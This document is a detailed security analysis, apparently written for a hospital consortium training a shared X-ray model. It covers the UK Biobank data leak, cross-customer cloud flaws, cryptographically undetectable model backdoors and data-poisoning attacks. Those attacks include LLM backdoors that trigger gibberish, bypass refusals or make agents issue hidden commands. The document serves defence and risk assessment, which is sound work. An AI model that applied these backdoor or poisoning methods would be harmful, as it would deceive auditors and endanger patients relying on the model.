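UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (June 2026) gives the fullest account. UK Biobank could match the coded identifiers in the records to the project that had received them, so even a seller's screenshot could show where data came from. At the Second Xiangya Hospital in China, a postgraduate not registered on the project logged in with a registered colleague's credentials, exported records and advertised them. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee did the same through a registered researcher's account. The third listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed identifiers issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital then obtained from the seller matched a project led by a hospital in Shanghai.

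Every institution on a UK Biobank project signs a contract that forbids it to sell or pass on the data. It must also confirm each year that everyone with access is properly registered. UK Biobank checks applicants' backgrounds and trains them before they log in. Despite these measures, someone else got hold of a registered researcher's account.

The export was possible because no person or program inspected the results that researchers took off the platform. Until 2024 researchers downloaded the data they needed. UK Biobank then moved almost all work onto the platform and marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still export their results, which journals require for publication. UK Biobank believes the sellers modified the records before exporting them, so that the platform treated the new files as results. The only safeguard against this was a rule, repeated in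 the training.

The minister described the incident to the Commons as a "legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, not a cyber-attack. Peers criticised that description in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). The committee's findings make the download look less legitimate, because the people using the genuine accounts were not entitled to them and the platform could not distinguish them from authorised users.

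#### A gap that UK Biobank knew about

In 2025 UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs England's health service, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until someone could check what left it. That spring a consultancy began specifying an automatic checker. UK Biobank published the tender, *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), on 12 February, two months before the anonymous email. In March medConfidential, a British campaign group for medical privacy, wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and no independent assessment.

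Cost was one reason for the delay. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Epic's staff review what leaves Cosmos, but a platform with tens of thousands of users produces far more files. A consortium that plans to give analysts accounts should therefore decide early who will check their files and how many files the checkers can handle each week.

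DNAnexus looks for unusual downloads only after they have happened, and UK Biobank's controls for finding exposed data did not flag any of the listings. The independent risk expert advising the committee concluded that, without the email, UK Biobank might never have known about them. It has since begun to search access logs going back to mid-2024, though these may be incomplete.

The committee relied heavily on the Chinese institutions' statements about their own staff, which UK Biobank could not verify, and it does not know who the sellers were working for, if anyone. The committee was part of UK Biobank's own board and was chaired by the head of the board's audit and risk committee, though it included outside members and the independent expert. The account of how the records left the platform fits the known gap and is probably right, but the claim that only a few individuals were involved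 is harder to rely on.

#### Recommendations and reopening

Of the committee's nine recommendations, the most important for other platforms is to check every file before it leaves, by hand at first and then mostly by machine. The committee believes this should make a repeat impossible, which seems too confident because someone on a borrowed account could still copy records from the screen. The committee also warned that a model trained on volunteers' records might reproduce them when prompted, so a checker built to spot tables of patients could miss the same information inside a model.

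Other recommendations deal with copies downloaded years earlier. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the change in 2024, and about 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. UK Biobank now plans to hire two outside organisations to report on deletion. The contract gave UK Biobank the right to audit, but deletion leaves little to inspect, so an outsider cannot tell whether an institution deleted its copy or hid it.

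Old copies of UK Biobank data had already leaked online. A *Guardian* investigation, described in GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci*, found that approved researchers had accidentally posted data along with their analysis code. One file listed hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, the journalists found that person's entry using only the month and year of birth and a major operation. UK Biobank says nobody is known to have identified a volunteer without that person's help, but the test shows that an acquaintance might need only those details to do so.

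UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopping analyses in mid-run, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, chief executive Collins (2026) postponed reopening to September, with no downloads at first, limited manual checking later in the year and an automatic system by early 2027. The platform missed the September date too. UK Biobank's conditions for reopening included outside assurance that the platform was secure and approval from the government bodies that supply health records. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent firm had cleared the platform but that official approval was still pending, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By late November reopening seemed close or under way. In *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), the University of Manchester invites users to a session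 on 16 December about a "staged reopening" but does not say whether anyone has regained access.

The reopened platform will also have two-factor login and automatic log-out after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. These measures would help against a stolen password or an unattended laptop, but less against the method used in April, since a researcher who lends a colleague a password can also share the login code.

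The European Health Data Space will make output control compulsory, and PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* recommends that Britain's planned Health Data Research Service set similar standards from the start. The long closure is a reason to do so before the service opens. A hospital consortium that discovered the same gap mid-project could lose half a year's work, even if no patient was harmed.

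### Flaws between customers

The usual list of adversaries omits the cloud provider's other customers. They hold no account on the hospitals' project, but their programs may run on the same machines, separated from the hospitals' programs only by the provider's software. In 2024 the security company Wiz showed twice that this separation can fail on services built for machine learning.

SAP's AI Core service lets customers train and run models. Researchers at Wiz signed up as ordinary customers and started a training job. A network filter was supposed to confine the job, but it ignored traffic from its own user ID, and the researchers could run their job under that ID. Beyond the filter, they found shared storage that required no password and held other customers' training data and code. They also reached an outdated administration tool that gave them control of the whole cluster. SAP fixed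 the flaws before Wiz published them.

The company Replicate runs models that its users upload. Wiz uploaded a model containing hostile code, which is possible because many model formats can carry programs as well as parameters. From inside its own compartment, the code could interfere with a connection to a queue that held many customers' requests. An attacker could have read those requests or changed the models' answers. Replicate also fixed the problem, and no one is known to have used either flaw in a real attack.

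For the ten hospitals, the SAP case is more worrying because it began with an ordinary training job and ended with access to other customers' datasets. The hospitals can ask for machines that no other customer uses, which costs more and closes off part of this route. They would still share the storage and administration tools behind those machines with other customers. A business associate agreement would require the provider to report such a theft, but only if the provider noticed it.

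### Why nobody has caught a provider

All the documented thefts here involved valid accounts. The account at Oracle Health belonged to a customer, and those at UK Biobank belonged to approved researchers, who were also responsible for the accidental postings. Planners therefore have good grounds to treat borrowed or stolen credentials, and misuse by accepted partners, as likely. The separation flaws are weaker evidence of danger because researchers found them, and no criminals are known to have done so.

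No cloud provider is publicly known to have deliberately sabotaged a customer's model. This is limited reassurance, because sabotage would not come to light the way the known incidents did, through extortionists contacting their victims or sellers advertising stolen data. A provider that had planted a backdoor would have every reason to hide it, and some backdoors escape any test of the finished model. The law also requires companies to report stolen patient data, but a hospital that noticed a model behaving oddly would normally have no duty to report it.

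Suppose planners start with a 1% chance that a provider is tampering with its customers' models, and that any tampering has a 5% chance of coming to light. If none is reported, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.95%. If tampering had a 90% chance of coming to light, the same lack of reports should lower it to about 0.1%. How much a lack of reports should reassure planners therefore depends on how easily tampering can be detected, and customers of a managed training service can usually see very little of what the provider does.

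Large providers would lose a lot if they were caught sabotaging a customer, which is a better reason to think sabotage is rare than the absence of reported incidents. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an engineer with a grudge or a government with a legal order. A bidder that offers its clean record as proof of good conduct should also be able to explain how its customers would have discovered misconduct.

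## A provider that tampers with the model

When the ten hospitals get their finished model back, their main way to check it is to test how well it reads X-rays they kept out of training. A dishonest provider therefore needs a model that passes this test and misbehaves only when the provider wants it to. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to make one.

In this threat model, the customer fixes the number, size and type of the model's layers and keeps a set of test images that the provider never sees. It accepts the model if accuracy on those images reaches a target, which might be set by the service contract or by the accuracy of a simpler model that the customer trained itself. The provider may do anything else, including adding false training examples or editing the parameters by hand. Because the design is fixed, the provider cannot add a second network to detect the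 trigger, so the ordinary network has to learn to recognise it alongside its real task.

Gu and colleagues first experimented with handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained a model as usual. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained without tampering, and the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the marked digits.

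The researchers then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, using triggers the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the model classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without triggers. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the model's last layers on Swedish signs, with the retrained model scoring 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones.

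The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and digit recognition was a toy problem even in 2017. Later attackers replaced the visible patch with faint patterns spread over the whole image, or with a slight warping of it, and found ways to edit parameters without any false training data. Defenders built tools such as Neural Cleanse. For each possible answer, this tool searches for the smallest change to the input that makes a model give that answer, and it treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. It works well on patches and less well on triggers spread across the image. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each new defence exploits traces left by current attacks, and attackers then learn to suppress those traces.

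### Why a held-out test set misses the trigger

Suppose the ten hospitals hold out 5,000 X-rays for testing, and the provider has trained the model to answer "no finding" whenever a certain pattern appears in the corner. None of the 5,000 images contains the pattern, so the model gets about the same score as a model that hadn't been tampered with. A larger test set helps only if it is likely to include the pattern by chance. If the pattern appears by chance in one image in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, a test on a billion X-rays has only about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

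The hospitals could add marks to the test images, but they would have to guess the right one. A ten-by-ten-pixel square has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white patterns. Neural Cleanse does better than guessing because it uses the model's parameters to guide the search.

An attacker could also choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a mark that one make of scanner leaves on its images. Nobody would then have to tamper with an X-ray to set it off, but the hospitals might discover the backdoor if their test set includes images from such a scanner.

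### What "undetectable" means

For years, "undetectable" meant only that current tools failed to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with a definition from cryptography. The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a model, with a dishonest one, which returns a model and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can reverse the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

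An auditor receives a model from one of the two procedures and must decide which one produced it. Let p₁ be the probability that the auditor answers "backdoored" when the model is backdoored, and p₀ the probability of the same answer when the model is honestly trained. An auditor who always answers "backdoored" has p₁ = p₀ = 1 but cannot tell the models apart, so the test depends on the gap between p₁ and p₀. The backdoor is undetectable if this gap is negligible for every auditor with a realistic amount of computing time. Negligible means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n as n, a security parameter that is roughly the length of the keys, grows.

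The definition has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. Under white-box undetectability, the auditor also has every parameter and the training data. Hospitals that send their X-rays to a model on the provider's machines have only black-box access, and the provider hardly needs a hidden trigger, since it could alter individual answers directly. Hospitals that receive the parameter file have white-box access.

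### A backdoor built from a digital signature

The black-box construction works for any model. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

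For the X-ray model, the attack might go like this:

1. The provider trains an honest model and generates a pair of keys.
2. It picks 2,049 pixels and reserves the lowest-order bit of each, the one that makes a difference of a single shade of grey. One bit will hold the answer the attacker wants and the other 2,048 will hold a signature.
3. It builds a small circuit into the network, which uses the public key to check whether those 2,048 bits are a valid signature of the rest of the image, including the answer bit.
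4. If the check fails, as it does for practically every image, the network gives the honest model's answer. If it succeeds, the network gives the answer in the reserved bit.
5. To use the backdoor, the provider chooses an answer, signs the image with the secret key and writes the bits into the reserved pixels.

In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this touches 0.2% of the pixels, and no radiologist would see the change.

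The altered model's output differs from the original's only on images that carry a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an image would have forged a signature. Reading all the parameters doesn't help the auditor find one, because the circuit contains only the public key. Copying the signature from one marked X-ray to another also fails, because the signature covers the rest of the image. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

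Someone with the parameter file may still find the checking circuit, even if they can't set it off. The circuit takes up extra room, so the ten hospitals would have a good chance of finding it if they had fixed the model's design exactly, as the customer does in BadNets. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which implements the attack for image classification, also reports that the circuit adds considerable computing overhead.

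In *Lecture 16*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) suggest overwriting the part of the input that could hold a signature. The hospitals could randomise the lowest bit of every pixel before passing an image to the model, which would destroy the signature above. But a provider that expected this could hide the signature in higher-order bits, or add error correction so that it survived some damage.

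### A backdoor in the random numbers

Fooling an auditor who has the parameters is harder, but Goldwasser and colleagues did it for a simpler kind of model, the random-features model. This model turns an input x into a long list of numbers called features. Each feature is cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random weights, b is a random number between 0 and 1, and g·x means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. Training leaves g and b fixed and sets only how much each feature counts in a final sum, whose sign is the model's answer.

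An honest provider draws the entries of g from a bell curve. A dishonest one picks a secret pattern s and draws each g so that it looks just as random but g·s is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an image then reverses the sign of every feature. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If g·s = 3.5, adding s changes the feature to cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, their sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

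The provider runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the doctored weights from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on similar problems. The proof that the trigger works assumes that the final sum is never extremely close to zero.

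In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this attack with two standard Python libraries, which is evidence that it needs no rare skills. They found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests, but a better test might find one, so this result adds little to the case for undetectability, which depends on the proof.

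The attack has two weaknesses for the provider. Anyone who obtains a marked image and its original can subtract one from the other to get the secret pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well.

### Closer to the models that hospitals use

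Hospitals wouldn't use a random-features model to read X-rays, since training adjusts nearly all the layers of a modern image network. Work published in 2026 deals with models closer to these networks, but its results are less certain or less general.

Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights that are never trained. The provider again changes only the random numbers. If the layer compresses enough, the honest and doctored models are so statistically similar that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The key lets its owner construct pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which could produce false negatives. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such pairs. The result requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances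 between inputs, which many networks don't do.

Choudhary and colleagues attack ordinary image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the parameters of the last layers and hiding it under random noise. On a standard set of photographs, the classifiers gave more than 93% of triggered images the attacker's label, while accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points. Three detection tools did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. They prove that finding the pattern is as hard as a well-studied statistical problem called sparse PCA, but their proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that also has added noise. Honest training doesn't normally end with added noise, so the proof doesn't rule out a test that looks for the noise.

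*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to the ten hospitals' project, which used two common network designs on images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. After normal training, the attacker strengthens a direction in the network's internal calculations that already separates two classes, then finds a small change to an image that pushes the calculations in that direction. One altered network classified 97% of melanoma images with such a change as dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 76%, against 75% for the unaltered model.

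The same altered images also fooled the untampered model 52% of the time, so part of the danger exists without any tampering. In other cases the backdoor reduced accuracy more, by up to nine points on the tissue images, which a customer with a good benchmark might notice. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network and task. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no practical test would find it.

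| Work | What the provider alters | Who fails to detect it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Training images and labels | A customer who tests only on clean images | Experiments |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | The network, by adding a checking circuit | Anyone who can only query the model | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random features | The random numbers | Any efficient auditor, even with all the parameters | Proof, if lattice problems are hard |
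| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers for the first layer | Any auditor, with a small margin of error | Statistical proof, for restricted designs |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Parameters of the last layers | Any efficient auditor comparing it with a noisy honest model | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | One layer, after training | The detection tools they tried | Experiments and a conjecture |

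Apart from BadNets, all these attacks need control of the parameters, the random numbers or the network itself, which a member hospital that corrupts its own images doesn't have. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what such a hospital can hide. If an attacker can act only through the labels of training examples, training must be able to learn the secret rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too. In tests on four language models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both scored about 50%, which is chance.

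The defender's half of this result depends on having examples of triggered inputs. The hospitals would probably have none until after an attack.

### What the proofs leave open

The 2022 proofs show that no efficient procedure can take any model from an untrusted provider and reliably tell whether it contains a backdoor. Inspection is still worthwhile, because a careless attacker may leave a crude trigger that Neural Cleanse can find. But a clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk.

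One way around this is to supervise the training by making the provider prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Such proofs have their own literature and add overhead. To guard against the attacks above, the proof must also cover the random numbers. The hospitals could supply these themselves, or several parties could generate them jointly so that no single party controls them. Supervision works best when the provider only rents out machines. The ten hospitals bought a managed service, in which the provider also chooses the method, so there may be no independently agreed program to check the training against.

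The hospitals could also alter the model after delivery, for example by training it further on their own images. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can make this useless by putting three copies of the network side by side and having them vote. Changing any one parameter affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to how the output would respond to a small change in it. Here the output doesn't respond, so training leaves the network unchanged. In practice the hospitals would probably notice that the model was three times the expected size or that further training did nothing. Whether the random-number backdoors can survive further training is an open question. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some cases and not in others. Enough further training would remove any ordinary backdoor, but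 by then the hospitals would have done much of the work they were paying the provider to do.

The hospitals could also run the model on several copies of each X-ray, each with different random noise added, and average the answers so that the noise masks a small trigger. They would have to know roughly how large a trigger to expect, and heavy noise makes the readings worse. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show a more basic problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers for a chosen image and everything close to it, so averaging over nearby images makes the wrong answer more consistent.

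Their alternative removes backdoors without detecting them. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input. The defender draws a random line through the suspect input, queries the model at two random points far along it, and extrapolates back, never querying the suspect input or its neighbours. If the model gives 14 at distance 2 and 16 at distance 3, the answer at distance 0 is 10. A backdoored model that still scores well must be right on most inputs, so its answers at random points are usually correct. The defender repeats the process and takes the median to limit the effect of any wrong answers.

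The method doesn't require trusting the model beyond its measured accuracy, but it works only when the true answers follow a simple mathematical form, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Whether an X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on its pixels in such a simple way, so the ten hospitals can't use the method yet.

### Would a provider do this?

A large provider would risk far more than it could gain by sabotaging a customer's model, though researchers have suggested ways to profit. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that trains a bank's loan model and then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them which digits to change to get approved. Similarly, a dishonest provider of the X-ray model might sell a mark to clinics that are paid for each treatment. Adding the mark to an X-ray would make the model report disease where there is none. But this income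 would be trivial to a company with billions in revenue, and the scheme requires access to both the training and the X-rays the model later reads. Someone with that access could often swap in another patient's image.

A provider seems very unlikely to sabotage a hospital's model as company policy. Even if customers could never detect the backdoor, managers, engineers and buyers would know about it, and any of them might talk.

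These restraints are much weaker for a rogue engineer or an intruder with a stolen password. To carry out the random-features attack, either would only need to change the code that generates random numbers.

A state may be patient enough to plan years ahead, and there is a precedent for tampering with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) cite Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency approved in 2006. Researchers warned in 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants could hold a secret key to it, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the National Security Agency held one. Reputable companies had built the generator into their products. One of them, the network equipment maker Juniper, announced in 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that someone had replaced the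 generator's constant. Juniper's reputation did not protect its customers, because the intruder had no connection to Juniper's business.

The hospitals should therefore ask a bidder whether one employee can change the training code or the random numbers without a second person's approval, and whether the provider will accept random numbers that the hospitals generate themselves.

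## A member institution that contributes corrupted data

A member hospital cannot tamper with the provider's code or random numbers, but it can influence everyone's model by contributing false data. All ten hospitals' images adjust the same parameters, and each hospital supplies about a tenth of the average training batch. For rare findings, one hospital's influence can be much greater. If a hospital put the label for the one-in-a-thousand finding on 250 X-rays that don't show it, the false examples would outnumber the pool's hundred or so genuine ones by more than two to one.

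Protected hardware doesn't stop a hospital from contributing false images, because sending them interferes with neither the machine nor the training program. In CalTrain, the protected-hardware system for pooled training by Gu and colleagues, each member encrypts its records with its own key and attaches a tag. The tag lets the hardware check who sent the records and whether anyone changed them on the way, and the system discards anything from an unregistered sender. A doctored X-ray from a registered hospital passes both checks. The encryption also makes the fraud harder to spot, because only the hospital that sent an image can look at it.

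### The release rule and the contamination attack

Hayes and Ohrimenko studied this kind of fraud in groups of up to about twenty members that train through a trusted central server. Each member sends the server one set of records for training and another for validation, which means testing the result. The server trains a pooled model on everybody's training records and a local model on each member's own. It then tests the pooled model and each member's local model on that member's validation records, and returns the local model unless the pooled one makes fewer errors.

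This release rule discourages members from sending junk. An attacker's junk would make the pooled model worse, so the other members would receive their local models, which the attacker can't influence. The attacker therefore has to send mostly useful data and hide a small amount of damage in it.

In a contamination attack, the attacker picks a label, one or more attributes, and a maximum number of records to alter. It starts with its own records that already have the chosen label and sets their attributes to the values it wants to link with that label. If it hasn't reached the maximum, it then changes both the attributes and the label in records with other labels. A reviewer who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong with the first group of records, because their labels are still correct.

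Suppose one of the ten hospitals wants the model to miss disease at a rival whose scanner prints a distinctive marker on every image. It adds the marker to its own healthy X-rays. If it needs more such images, it also adds the marker to X-rays that show disease and relabels them "no finding". The rival's images already carry the marker, so the attacker doesn't need access to them.

Hayes and Ohrimenko measure success by contamination accuracy, the percentage of test records with the chosen attributes that the model assigns to the chosen label. This includes records for which that label is correct, so the figure before the attack matters as much as the figure after it.

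The experiments used three datasets, each split among ten members, and some of the training records were altered. For the two datasets of personal records, Adult and Credit Card, each member held 2,000 of the 20,000 training records. The table gives average contamination accuracy over 50 runs.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | False link | No altered records | 5% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
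| Adult | A person's education level | Black people and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Whether a customer defaults | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | The topic of an online post | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | The topic of an online post | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The pooled model was still more accurate overall than the local models in every case, so the server would have released the contaminated model to all ten members. The pooled model's lead shrank as the number of altered records grew. Because the datasets were small, Hayes and Ohrimenko tested every model on one shared validation set instead of giving each member its own. The experiment therefore shows little about how the rule would work among hospitals with very different patients.

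Five per cent of the pool is a lot for one member to falsify. In these tests it was half of the attacker's own records, and for the ten hospitals it would be 5,000 X-rays, half of one hospital's contribution. Even then, most records with the chosen attribute did not get the false label. Such an attack would not harm every patient from a rival's scanner, but it might make the rival's model look unreliable.

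### Why ordinary checks miss it

The attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy because it affects few records. If 2% of a hospital's test images carry the marker and the attack makes the model misread 22% of those, overall accuracy falls by only 0.44 percentage points, a drop that a hospital gaining three points from pooling would hardly notice.

Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried three more specific checks. They measured how often the model was right when it gave each label, which exposed the attack on the Adult dataset when a tenth of the pool was false. The signal was weaker when fewer records were altered. With the twenty topics of News20, the results for each label varied too much for the check to be reliable.

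Another check used a statistical test on each pair of members to see whether an attribute was distributed differently between their records. When the attacker had altered only 1% of its own records, pairs that included it looked no different from honest pairs. When it had altered more than 5%, the difference was clear. An attacker that altered half its records, as in the main experiment, would probably have stood out on Adult. But the test works only if honest members have similar data. A children's hospital and a chest clinic have good reasons to differ, and the test would flag them both. It also needs a list of attributes to compare, so it could be used on a table of customers but not on X-rays.

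In another experiment, a model was trained on nine members' data and tested on the tenth's, with the expectation that it would do badly on false records. When between 1% and 8% of the training set was false, the difference between its performance on false and true records was negligible. The method also requires training an extra model for each member.

Unlike a secret trigger, the attribute occurs naturally in the hospitals' own test images, so a hospital that tested the model separately on images from each scanner would see the extra errors. But it is hard to know which groups to test. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 760 groups that combine two of them, such as single men, and many would contain too few patients to judge. It still seems worth testing the groups that a rival would have most reason to target, and requiring the pooled model to beat the local one on each.

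### A second network that guesses the hospital

Hayes and Ohrimenko propose a defence that relies on the false link appearing only in the attacker's data. It doesn't require knowing the attribute, the label or the attacker. During training, a second network receives the main model's output for each record, but not the record itself, and learns to predict which member supplied the record. The main model learns to predict the right labels while making the second network's predictions less accurate.

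If L_f measures how well the main model predicts labels and L_g how well the second network identifies which member supplied the data, the main model is trained to maximise L_f − c × L_g and the second network to maximise L_g. The number c sets how much predictive performance is given up to hide the members' identities, and Hayes and Ohrimenko found that c = 3 worked on all their datasets. In the X-ray example, a model that had learned to link the marker with "no finding" would give unusual outputs on the attacker's images. The second network could use these outputs to recognise the attacker, so training would push the main model to drop the link.

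A model defended with this method, called adversarial training, had higher overall accuracy on all three datasets than either the undefended pooled model or the local models. On Adult, its contamination accuracy stayed close to a local model's no matter how many records the attacker altered. A variant that pushes the second network's guesses towards equal odds for every member still reduced the damage when the attacker controlled seven of the ten members.

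The defence also reduced accuracy only slightly when members' data differed. Hayes and Ohrimenko divided the Adult dataset among nine members by occupation, and overall accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.9%. A separate network correctly identified which member a record came from 64.2% of the time without the defence and 19.3% with it, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. The defence therefore also gives some privacy by making it harder to link a patient's record to a hospital.

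Hayes and Ohrimenko also prove that the false records have no influence on the answers if the main model predicts as well as possible and the second network can do no better than chance. They acknowledge that such a model may not exist, because a member's identity may be relevant to the right answer, and that training may not find it even if it exists.

The bigger concern for hospitals is that the defence targets any pattern peculiar to one member, including genuine ones. If only one of the ten hospitals treats a rare lung disease, the patterns the model learns from its images could look much like contamination. Learning from such a hospital is a large part of the reason to pool data. The defence was also tested only on tables and short texts, not medical images, and against an attacker who did not try to evade it. If an intruder planted the same false link at all ten hospitals, the second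 network would not detect it, because it looks for differences between them.

### How many bad examples an attacker needs

Enlarging the pool may not protect a language model from a dishonest member. Research on poisoning has usually measured an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data, which implies that a member is less dangerous when it contributes a smaller share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows. The paper was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

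The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

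They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic warns in its summary of the study that these were simple, low-stakes backdoors, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that models normally receive afterwards. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

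Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes one that makes AI agents, which are models that can use other software, issue hidden commands. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only at about 1,000.

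Anthropic also argues that the exact number matters less to attackers than the difficulty of getting any chosen document into the training data. A member hospital avoids that difficulty because the consortium has agreed to train on whatever it sends. Defenders can normally inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it, but they lose this advantage if hospitals encrypt their contributions, unless the inspection runs inside the protected hardware.

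Poisoned text can also do damage without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. According to NYU Langone, the hospital group where the lead researcher works, the team showed that an attacker could hide fake articles in the invisible code of web pages for data collectors to pick up. Hospitals that pool doctors' notes face a similar risk from their own members, and any project that starts from a language model trained on web text faces the risk from the web as well.

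Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its combined score for catching harm and avoiding false alarms was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five of the statements it flagged was harmless. The filter checks written claims, so it would not help with a model that only labels X-rays.

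### Does a near-constant number hold for images?

The best evidence that it does comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which predates the language-model study and describes attacks on models that learn by matching images with captions. In its experiments, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With only 75, the attack worked well up to a million examples and weakened at two and three million. A fixed number therefore seems to be enough for these models only if it is large enough.

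Recent work on medical images has no comparable result because it varies the percentage of poisoned images, not the size of the dataset. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained a small network to recognise pneumonia in 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Poisoned images had a false label and a white 3-by-3-pixel square near the bottom right corner. Poisoning 1% of the images, about 47, made the network give the attacker's label to 98.9% of marked test images. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning. On a full-sized X-ray, a square covering the same share of the picture would be about 110 pixels wide, so a radiologist could easily see it.

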